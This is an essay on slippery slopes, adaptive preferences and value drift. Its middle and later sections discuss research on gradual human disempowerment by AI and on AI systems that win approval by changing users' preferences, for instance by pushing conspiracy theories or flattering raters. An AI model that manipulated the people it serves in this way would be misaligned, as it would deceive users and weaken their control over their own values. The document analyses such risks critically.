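Budolfson raises a case that is harder for the standard theory to handle. Someone at exactly the best setting gets a single offer of $10,000 to move up by one. Accepting seems reasonable even though, by assumption, it leaves the person very slightly worse off. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that if such puzzles are only instances of the sorites, they give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

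### A plan fixed in advance

Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. If he foresaw all the relevant facts, including his later preference for one more step, that preference is no reason to change the plan. Michael Bratman adds a test of regret, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes. If wanting the next setting makes him abandon the plan at 300, it will do the same at 301 and every later setting, so he can foresee that he will regret giving in.

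White objects that this explains too little, because someone who drifts all the way to setting 1,000 without ever making a plan has plainly gone wrong but has broken no plan. White would judge the self-torturer by the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not he made any.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the plan is what matters. If someone plans to stop at 25 and stops at 26 instead, it is hard to say what was irrational about it. They compare living without much pain to writing a good book, which takes many hours of work although no particular hour is essential. On their view, the self-torturer's mistake lies in the whole pattern of choices and need not lie in any single choice. He is always permitted to refuse the money, and he must do so before it is too late. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each advance would better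 satisfy the person's preferences, but denies that anyone ought to do what they could do only by responding badly to their reasons.

These answers make it rational to stop but do not specify where. Budolfson doubts that a person at 0, who has never lived with such pain or wealth, could make a wise plan. He advises advancing until you can tell that you are past the best point, and then stopping. He compares this to a game with a secret number between 1 and 1,000. On day *n*, a player who stays in wins $10,000 if the number is greater than *n* and otherwise loses $100. The player should stay in until the first loss and then leave.

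This advice depends on the loss being small. If the loss were $5 million, the player should leave after about 500 days, when the chance of losing on the next day reaches about 1 in 500. If it were $10 million, the player should never start. The advice also requires people to recognise when they have gone too far. The self-torturer can do this because his preferences stay the same and he can try setting 0 every week. People who had left the settled range might no longer have the firm judgments needed to notice that they had left, and nobody can try a future society for a week and then return.

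### Steps that change the next choice

The self-torturer gets the same offer every week, but many real decisions change the options that follow. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as a situation where a decision you may like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision you oppose. The steps can be large and easy to tell apart.

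One of his examples concerns street cameras. Suppose that 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras whose recordings are soon erased, and 60 per cent want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. In each of the two groups that favour cameras, 30 per cent would vote against them because they cost too much. A proposal for the full system would get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, but a proposal for basic cameras would get 56 per cent and pass. Once the basic cameras are in place, the additions cost almost nothing, so all 60 per cent vote for them. The people who wanted only basic cameras helped to bring about the result they liked least, although no voter's view of surveillance changed.

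A slope can also keep people from going back. In another of Volokh's examples, any change in the law needs 55 per cent of the vote. Some voters would rather keep marijuana legal, but they dislike an unenforced ban even more than a strict one. A strict ban would get only 50 per cent at first. But a mild ban gets 60 per cent, and stricter enforcement then gets 60 per cent too. After that, only 50 per cent would vote to make marijuana legal again, so the strict ban stays.

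Volokh describes several other mechanisms. Once guns are registered, the government knows where they are and might have legal grounds for a search, which would make confiscation easier. A first victory can give a movement momentum, and a law that discourages people from owning guns reduces the number of voters who would defend gun ownership. People may also ignore each change because it is small, like the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Volokh retells that parable in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, but says he has not checked it.

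Volokh argues that the "we" who can stop a process now may not be the same people as the "we" who would need to stop it later. The voters who could stop it today may not have a majority tomorrow, even if they never change their minds. This answers the argument, often made by optimists, that if we can stop now, we will be able to stop later. It is also the best reply to the claim that people will push back against drift, because earlier steps may have made resistance harder or left those who want to resist outnumbered.

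### Steps taken by many people

A bad result can also come from many separate choices that nobody combines into one decision. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes a railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. It was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, bus or plane whenever they could. The line lost money and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions", which became the title of his 1966 article.

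Suppose the line lost $150,000 a year, and 10,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year, or $200,000 in total, to keep it available for bad weather. The line was then worth keeping, but the railway sold only individual journeys, and no single resident's choice to drive on a sunny day would have closed it. According to the website Living Economics, people make small decisions in markets and only a government can put the large one to voters, but governments often fail to do so because of special interests or a lack of foresight.

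*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI systems do most of the work, people are no longer needed, and their deliberate influence also weakens because they have less money and cannot usefully strike.

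This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to faster competitors. Workers have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes them easier to replace. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so changes in each area weaken the protections in the others. The process therefore combines Kahn's problem with Volokh's. It is also harsher than the Ithaca case, because a company that refuses to adopt AI may go out of business, whereas a resident who kept taking the train gave up only some comfort.

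Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may keep getting richer while they control a shrinking share of the economy. Each year could compare well with the one before, so prosperity would hide the loss of influence. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to come later, through controlling how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met.

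In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises this account for treating technology as the main force and people as almost passive. In that account, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect from a technology as well as its actual effects, much as a rumour of failure can start a run on a sound bank. Fear of losing control could therefore produce organised resistance long before the loss is complete.

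Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that people may notice the problem, but argue that coordination is difficult when the same pressures affect the economy, politics and culture together. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance can fail, so the outcome could still be bad. Jedlička himself expects that the social conflict could be among the most serious disruptions.

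The link between work and influence is also uncertain. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have savings and votes, and governments try to please them. But they live in states that still depend on other people's labour, so their position shows little about what would happen in a state that needed no human labour. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has ever seen these systems operate without depending on people's work. The mechanism is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of how far it would go.

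### When there is a place to stop

A slippery-slope argument fails if enough people will defend a stopping place along the way. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no cameras, 40 per cent want basic ones and 30 per cent want face recognition, and everyone at either extreme prefers basic cameras to the opposite extreme. Basic cameras then beat both alternatives by 70 to 30. Volokh concludes that the moderates in such a case can safely vote for the first step.

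A sensible line helps only if other people will draw it in the same place when the time comes. A constitutional right can help by making the later step much harder to take. It can also make the first step easier, since people who like a modest measure no longer have to reject it for fear of what might follow. Volokh calls the loss of modest measures to this fear the "slippery slope inefficiency". Excessive fear of drift would cause the same loss if it led people to refuse safe improvements.

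The edge of the settled range is a poor stopping place because nobody can see exactly where it is. People could agree on a clear marker well inside it, but the 70 per cent majorities in the camera example last only as long as opinions stay fixed. Volokh includes attitude change among his mechanisms because people often take a law's existence as evidence that it is right. Few people might still defend the marker by the time the world reached it, even if most would defend it today.

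## When people accept the new situation, have their values settled?

Opinions can also change for good reasons. If people approve of each new situation once they live in it, the settled range may have grown to include it. An optimizer that moved the world a long way by approved steps would then have done no harm. But people can approve of a situation because they understand it better, or only because they have got used to it.

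### Settling and adaptation

A judgment has settled when further information and reflection would no longer change it, however people came to hold it. People adapt when their judgment shifts because they have grown used to new conditions, whether or not they would endorse the shift on reflection. Suppose a woman moves to a house beside a motorway and says after a year that the noise is fine. If she sleeps well and would still choose the house after a month somewhere quiet, her judgment has probably settled. If the noise still wakes her and she has only stopped mentioning it, she has adapted.

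Both women would give the same answer in a survey. Three further questions help to separate them:

- Does the judgment survive more information and reflection?
- Do people who arrived by other routes share it?
- Would earlier selves endorse the process of change?

Telling people about the alternatives can reveal whether their judgment depends on not knowing them, although whoever supplies the information can also select it. Asking people who arrived by other routes checks whether approval depends on the particular series of steps. If only those who took the steps slowly approve, the slowness may be producing their approval. The question for earlier selves is whether they would endorse the process, rather than the result. A student can endorse four years of studying philosophy without knowing what she will believe at the end, but few people would endorse being lied to or worn down.

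### A case of resignation

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In what he called adaptive preference formation, a person stops wanting something because it is out of reach, without deciding to stop. Elster contrasted this with learning. Someone who gave up on the grapes only because they were out of reach should want them again when they come within reach, whereas someone who has tasted them and found them sour will still leave them alone.

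The economist Amartya Sen used such cases to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing. In a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water but did not consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme taught them about health and their rights, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker.

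The women's earlier acceptance fails on all three questions. It ended once they were better informed, people who had grown up with clean water would not have shared it, and hardly anyone would choose to form an opinion about water through deprivation and ignorance. The programme's claims about water and disease were true, and the women could check them against their own lives, so the programme did more than replace one influence with another.

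A preference that starts as an adjustment to circumstances can still become settled. The philosopher Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that such preferences can be rational if the person would endorse them on reflection. A runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury and comes to love it has no reason to distrust that love because of how it began.

### A case of moral progress

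A commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education points out that most people who condemned slavery in the 1850s would have rejected marriage between black and white people. Most of their descendants accept it. An observer from 1855 might have seen this as drift, with each generation getting used to what had shocked the last.

The later acceptance of interracial marriage holds up well when people are better informed. Many of the old objections rested on false beliefs about heredity, and acceptance has survived the correction of those beliefs. People also came to accept it by different routes, some through Christian teaching, others through arguments about liberty, and others because a relative married someone of another race.

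Earlier selves are harder to satisfy. An abolitionist might have endorsed open debate and closer acquaintance between the races while rejecting the marriages they would lead to. A slaveholder would have rejected the process too, since it let black people speak for themselves. If every earlier self had a veto, we would have to reject one of the clearest cases of moral progress. It seems reasonable to discount an objection that amounts to refusing to hear certain people, but doing so relies on a value the slaveholder did not hold. The question is therefore more useful for detecting deception and pressure than for resolving deep moral disagreement.

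### Baselines that people inherit

Adaptation does not require anyone to change their mind. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. If stocks fall by 20 per cent during each career, about two thirds of the fish will have gone after five careers, though no scientist will have seen stocks fall by more than a fifth.

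Pauly wanted scientists to use old anecdotes. In one, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed in the 1920s by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. A biologist who hears a story like that has a fixed reference point and may no longer regard today's stocks as healthy.

Baselines can also move within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared each week's temperature in each county with the average for the same week in 1981–1990, and counted the posts about weather. Unusually cold weeks in cold places drew extra comment at first, but the extra comment disappeared where people had experienced similar cold for more than five years in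 a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the more recent years.

The researchers then measured mood in posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made the language more negative, and they continued to do so after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on conditions that still made them unhappy, like the woman whom the motorway still wakes. (Moore and colleagues describe this as normalization without adaptation, because they use "adaptation" to mean that the conditions do less harm.)

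The researchers also applied the moving baseline to climate projections with high emissions. Warming over the century is very large when measured from 1981–2010, but it stays only slightly above zero when measured from recent experience, and about 26 per cent of years would then seem cooler than expected. As in the reservoir example, the reference point shifts, here because people's memories reset it. But the study compared places and did not follow individuals, and people can post less about the cold without approving of it. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* adds that the study did not examine whether people's views on climate change had shifted.

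### Dots, faces and research proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) ran seven laboratory studies with 342 Harvard students in all. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each was blue. At the start, half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students, that share then fell to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mixture did not change how they judged the dots.

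The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer. It also persisted when they asked students to be consistent and promised $10 to the five most consistent, although the money seemed to weaken it. In another study, 84 students acted as ethics reviewers and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For some of them, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

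Here people became stricter as wrongdoing became rarer, so getting used to new conditions does not always make people more tolerant. The reverse case matters more for drift towards a worse world. When the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 per cent, students called fewer of the intermediate dots blue. If moral judgments behave the same way, people surrounded by more wrongdoing would call less of it wrong. That study had only 22 participants, and the researchers did not repeat it with faces or ethical proposals.

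The evidence that such shifts happen because change is gradual, as in the story of the boiling frog, is mixed. Levari and colleagues found no significant difference between students who saw blue dots become rare gradually and students who saw them become rare abruptly. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley showed people coloured squares that changed step by step, for example from blue to green. They looked for signs that people keep using the first colour name for too long. The order of the squares did affect the answers, but people tended to switch early. They would call a borderline square green when coming from blue, and call the same square blue when coming from green.

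These results show that people can keep using a word while their standard for applying it changes, and that a warning may not prevent this. A yearly survey of whether people find their conditions acceptable could therefore record steady approval even as those conditions keep changing. The results cannot show that people's values have changed. Nobody has a stake in whether a dot is blue, each dot was on the screen for half a second, and judgments of the clearest cases hardly changed. The ethical proposals come closer to real moral judgment, but they too involved quick decisions by one person in one sitting.

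Not every shift is a mistake. Levari and colleagues note that a shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. The researchers could have tested whether the ethics reviewers' new standard had settled by showing the reviewers their early and late verdicts side by side and asking which they stood by. They did not, so the data fit either a lapse in consistency or a more careful standard.

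### When the influence comes from an AI system

People may also grow used to a machine's judgments. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy overall, and they leaned slightly towards sad. An AI system trained on their answers leaned further. New participants who saw the system's answers then became more likely to answer "sad" themselves. The bias grew more than when people interacted with other people, and participants often did not realise how much the system had affected them.

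The Debrief reported that participants were less easily influenced when the researchers told them the AI's answers came from a person. It also reported that accurate AI systems improved people's judgments, so the same openness to influence can help or harm. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Better evidence probably helped produce that change, and the change would do well on the question about information.

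Later work has moved from single judgments to long relationships. Dohnány and colleagues propose that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's beliefs, and that in extreme cases this contributes to psychiatric illness. They offer a framework for explaining such harms but do not measure how common they are.

### Whose preferences should count?

An optimizer that needs approval could therefore obtain it by changing the people who give it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built models of this situation. A person's state of mind, *θ*, determines how they score each action, and the AI system's actions can change *θ*. A designer then has to choose which state of mind does the scoring. Over *H* steps, with *a*ₜ as the action at step *t*, the main options are to maximize

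- the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ; *θ*₀), which uses initial preferences,
- the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ; *θ*ₜ), which uses the preferences current at each step, or
- the sum of *R*(*a*ₜ; *θ*_H), which uses final preferences.

In one example, a system can at each step either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a believer. If the system does nothing, he stays in his natural state or returns to it. In his natural state, he scores each showing at −100 and each step without one at 10. As a believer, he scores each showing at 100 and each step without one at −100. The table gives the totals over ten steps if he starts in his natural state.

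| What the system does | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows conspiracy theories | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always shows them | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

The system leaves Bob alone only if it optimizes for his initial preferences. If it optimizes for his current preferences at each step, influencing him loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each of the other nine. Influencing him is worthwhile as long as the process lasts at least three steps. If the system optimizes for his final preferences, influencing him is worthwhile even for a single step, because Bob is a believer by the time he judges the outcome. Carroll and colleagues argue that common ways of training language models resemble this last case, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

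Optimizing for initial preferences works well here only because of what Bob believes at the start. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and draw him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again at intervals may not help, because once the system has kept him in his beliefs, he will ask it to continue. An optimizer that consults people before every step has the same problem if earlier steps have shaped their answers.

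Carroll and colleagues then retell the example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and lying on her sofa, and she does not want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise. Once she is energetic, she is glad of the encouragement and wants it even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to encourage Diana. No formula based only on the scores can match their judgments in both cases.

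The two cases differ in how the person changed. Bob would probably stop approving if he had better information about the conspiracies, and he did not want to become a believer. Diana still approves when she is better informed, many people who exercise for other reasons share her approval, and she might well have asked for the nudge after a good rest. If she had never wanted it even when rested, her case would look more like Bob's. One could object that tiredness is a mood, not a set of values. Carroll and colleagues accept that their models combine moods, beliefs and values, because methods for learning people's preferences do not separate them reliably either.

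They compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and each either encouraged some unwanted influence or was too cautious. The most cautious one approves a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it also forbids the trainer from encouraging Diana. It would have forbidden the health programme in Andhra Pradesh too, if those women could have reached any state of mind in which they preferred to be left alone.

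### Earlier and later judges

The best reason to trust later judgments is that later people have lived with the result. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning that people cannot know beforehand what they will be like and that having them can change what people value. For example, a parent's view of parenthood includes something that a childless person's view lacks. Most moral progress also gave people something their earlier views lacked, because they came to know those they had excluded.

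But if we trust people's later judgments, an optimizer gets credit for making them satisfied, whether or not their new situation is worth being satisfied with. It also gets credit when they are only resigned to it. The widows near Calcutta had years of experience of their own health, and their reports were still a poor guide to it.

Earlier judgments have the advantage that the optimizer could not have shaped them. Someone who asks an AI assistant to refuse any later request for fast food is using this advantage, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. But ignorance, prejudice and other influences have shaped earlier judgments too, and the day a system was switched on is an arbitrary cutoff.

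Following earlier judgments can also make a person miserable without any lock-in. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could give him the motivation he lacks. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will keep encouraging him, although he now scores every further step at −10.

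One compromise is to give weight to past, present and future selves, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew recommends for a person's own choices. With equal weight on Bob's initial and final preferences, always showing him conspiracy theories scores 0 and never showing them scores 100, so the system doesn't show them. But if a believer scored each showing at 150 instead of 100, always showing them would score 250 and win. A system would then have a reason to make its converts as enthusiastic as possible. Even with weighting, we still need to ask how a preference came about, which seems to matter much more than when the judgment was made.

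### Governing the change itself

Two proposals from 2026 would regulate how AI systems change people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) would let a system pursue a person's estimated well-being only within five constraints. The system must not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values, shift their preferences beyond a set limit, or increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. The person must also endorse the whole course of events at the end.

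These constraints do better together than apart. Bob the believer would endorse his conversion, so endorsement at the end offers him no protection. The constraint on factual errors would protect him if the theories were false, and so would the limit on influence. That limit starts from the gap at each time *t*,

Δ(*t*) = distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline.

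The sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed *δ*. The second condition limits the total distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. If a person drifts 0.01 further from the baseline at every step and *δ* is 0.5, the system must stop adding to the gap after 50 steps, however slow the drift was. The baseline therefore works as a fixed reference, like the never-acted state in research on side effects. A real speed limit would compare each gap with the one before it, so it would let slow drift continue.

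The moral judgment depends mostly on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some uses and a human tutor for education. They admit that comparing a person with how they would be without the system is inadequate when life without it would involve addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences and where to set the limits, and they have not yet tested the framework.

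Tomašev and colleagues worry more about systems that hold people back. In their model, an assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and moves it a fraction *λ* towards the user's present values at each step. Its influence pulls the user a fraction *α* back towards that picture, while experience pulls the user a fraction *w* towards the values that best suit present conditions. If conditions change at a steady rate, the user ends up behind them by

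(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*) steps.

With their standard settings, *α* = *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for a user the assistant does not influence. Yet the gap between the user and the assistant's picture of them stays at 10 steps, however strong the influence. The assistant seems to understand the user about as well as ever, so the user has no reason to stop using it. The researchers call this a trust trap, and they suggest weakening the assistant's influence whenever the user falls far behind.

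This would reduce lock-in, but it assumes that someone knows which values suit the new conditions. It also counts adjusting to them as success, so a woman who stopped wanting clean water where there was none could score better than one who kept demanding it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the problem and say that resisting a social change is sometimes a moral duty. Their model measures how closely people follow their surroundings, which both settling and adaptation can increase.

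Telling the two apart would require asking people whose judgments the system has not shaped, and such people may become hard to find. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, argue that habits formed with language models spread from users to the people around them. If so, even someone who has never used an assistant may have judgments that assistants helped shape. A developer could introduce a system in some places later than others and compare people's judgments in the meantime, but this would work only while the places still waiting stay fairly separate from the rest.

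## Can values settle as fast as the world changes?

Comparing people's judgments across places takes years, and the world changes in the meantime. Even if people eventually settle every question an optimizer's steps raise, they may do so too late to judge the next step. Whether the world stays inside the settled range depends on how fast the world changes and how fast the range widens.

### Two speeds

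Suppose the settled range extends 10 units from today's world and widens by 0.5 units a year, while the world moves 2 units a year in one direction. The world gets 1.5 units closer to the edge of the range each year, so it leaves the range after 10/1.5 years, or about 6.7. In general, if the range extends *R* units and widens by *s* a year, and the world moves *v* a year, the world leaves the range after *R*/(*v* − *s*) years. If the range widens at least as fast as the world moves, which in this example means 2 units a year or more, the world never leaves it.

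When values settle almost as fast as the world changes, settling them slightly faster helps a great deal. If the range that values cover widens by 1 unit a year, people have 10 years before the world moves outside it. At 1.5 units a year, people have 20 years, and at 1.9 they have 100.

The formula assumes that both speeds are constant. Suppose the range widens by 2 units a year, which is just enough to keep up with the world's initial speed of 2, but that speed rises by 0.2 every year. After *t* years the world has gone 0.1*t*² units further than it would have at a constant speed, so it leaves the range after 10 years. The range must also widen in the direction the world is moving. For example, a society could spend 30 years settling what it thinks about embryos and be no better prepared to judge an artificial companion.

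A bigger difficulty is that neither speed has an agreed unit. Researchers could measure how fast the world moves by counting new users of a technology or jobs that machines take over, and how fast the range widens by using poll results or court rulings. But they cannot subtract rulings per year from users per year. A common unit might be the amount of change that raises disagreement between readings of human values by a fixed amount, but nobody has measured that. The model therefore cannot predict a date. It can only help by drawing attention to how long people take to settle hard questions and how much the world changes in that time.

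### The same people, asked again

Asking people to make the same moral judgment again is one way to test whether it is stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with decisions about kidney transplants. In each session, people saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Those who completed all five took a little over eight days on average.

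People changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and changed their answers more often when some considerations favoured each patient. Participants also disagreed with each other on the pairs where individuals wavered. If this pattern holds elsewhere, it could help to locate the edge of the settled range.

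To separate real change from noise, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each feature of the patients. If someone's answers vary while the weights stay the same, the variation is probably noise, but if the weights shift, the person may be changing their mind. Models from different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). When the researchers split people at the median for steadiness of answers and steadiness of weights, 147 were steady in both, 153 were unsteady in both, and 104 were steady in only one.

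The people with steady answers relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. Practice may have clarified their views, or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The researchers also trained a separate AI model on each person's choices. These models mispredicted the unsteady group's choices 16 percentage points more often than the steady group's, and in three of four tests their errors on the unsteady group grew over time.

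These cases were imaginary, and a week is too short for values to settle or drift very far. The result is more useful as a measure of noise in people's answers. If a person's answer to a hard question can change one time in five within days, a single changed answer a year later is poor evidence that their values have changed.

### Changed minds and new generations

Longer surveys can show whether changes last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same US adults three times at intervals of about two years. They compared two accounts of how a person's answer *y* at interview *t* comes about. In the active updating model, people start from their last answer and add whatever has influenced them since:

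*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *ν*ₜ.

In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency *U*, and the influences *ν*ₜ wear off:

*y*ₜ = *U* + *ν*ₜ.

Interviewing each person in a large group three times is enough to compare the models. If changes last, people's third answers should resemble their second answers more than their first. If changes wear off, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

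Across 183 questions, the answers fitted settled dispositions better on the whole, though lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then tested each question separately in each group of interviewees, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of these sets and active updating in 16 per cent, and the rest were unclear. Only three questions, about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home, showed updating in every group.

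"Settled" has a weaker meaning here than in the settled range: a person tends to return to the same answer, which may depend on a mistake that nobody has ever challenged. But the finding suggests that adults changing their minds will not widen the range quickly, since few of them make a lasting change within four years.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, disputes the idea that lasting change is rare in adults. Six long-running studies from five countries, covering 428 measures of attitudes and values, gave strong evidence that people change lastingly as they go through life, though the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. A four-year study could still find that lasting change is rare, because it can easily miss slow changes that add up over 30 years.

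Opinion can also move fast. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, note that the share of US adults who wanted legal marijuana rose from about 35 per cent in 2006 to nearly 60 per cent in under ten years. They also show that such a rise reveals little about individuals. If the average answer moves by 0.1, everyone may have moved by 0.1, or a tenth of people may have moved by 1 while the rest stayed put. Even repeated interviews can rarely identify who changed. The difference matters when judging whether values have settled, because a few people who have reasoned their way to a new view are in a very different position from a whole population that has shifted slightly without noticing.

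Much of the change in public opinion comes from younger people replacing older ones. In *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?*, the data scientist Allen Downey combined 64,632 people's answers to 53 questions between 1972 and 2024. The average share of conservative answers fell by 16.4 percentage points. About 11.8 of those points, or 72 per cent, came from this replacement, and only 4.6 came from people changing their views. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports a similar result for six of eight questions, with gay marriage and marijuana as the exceptions.

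The pattern extends beyond the United States. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, compared answers to 56 questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Most opinions barely changed. The researchers also asked 802 people how hard each question would be for their compatriots to discuss, and abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest in most countries. The harder a subject was to discuss, the more changes in opinion tended to come from new generations, though the effect was modest. An optimizer that altered how people live and die would raise questions of this kind.

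If values settle only as new generations replace old ones, they settle slowly. With adult lives of about 60 years, newcomers replace about a sixth of all adults in a decade. Replacement also doesn't show that a new view has survived reflection, because the newcomers may never have considered the old one, like the fisheries scientists who took depleted stocks as normal.

### What people settled about IVF and brain death

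The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, was born in July 1978. According to Lantos, the theologian Paul Ramsey objected that the children could not consent to the research that created them, and the biologist James Watson expected them to have birth defects. Yet a Gallup poll a month after the birth found that 60 per cent of Americans approved of IVF, according to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. By 2024, 82 per cent considered it morally acceptable, as The Hill's *82 percent say IVF is morally acceptable* reported. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that approval also rose significantly in Australia over 20 years of polling.

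A majority therefore approved of IVF long before anyone could know how the children would turn out. Their approval may have been right, but it could hardly have been settled. More than a million IVF babies had been born by 2003, when Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* was published, and that experience gave people fairly good reason to stop fearing birth defects.

By 2024, after 46 years of IVF, most Americans accepted the practice but still disagreed about what people owe to an embryo. Treatment often leaves frozen embryos over, and Gallup found that 49 per cent of Americans think it acceptable to destroy them, while 43 per cent think it wrong. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 91 per cent of those who seldom or never attend religious services accepted IVF itself, but only 63 per cent of weekly churchgoers did. When Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that year that early embryos are children,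 clinics in the state suspended treatment until lawmakers protected them a few weeks later.

The law on brain death settled before people's values did. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. A model law of 1981, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, made the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain one of two legal grounds for declaring death in the United States. Hospitals now use this rule routinely, and much organ transplantation depends on it.

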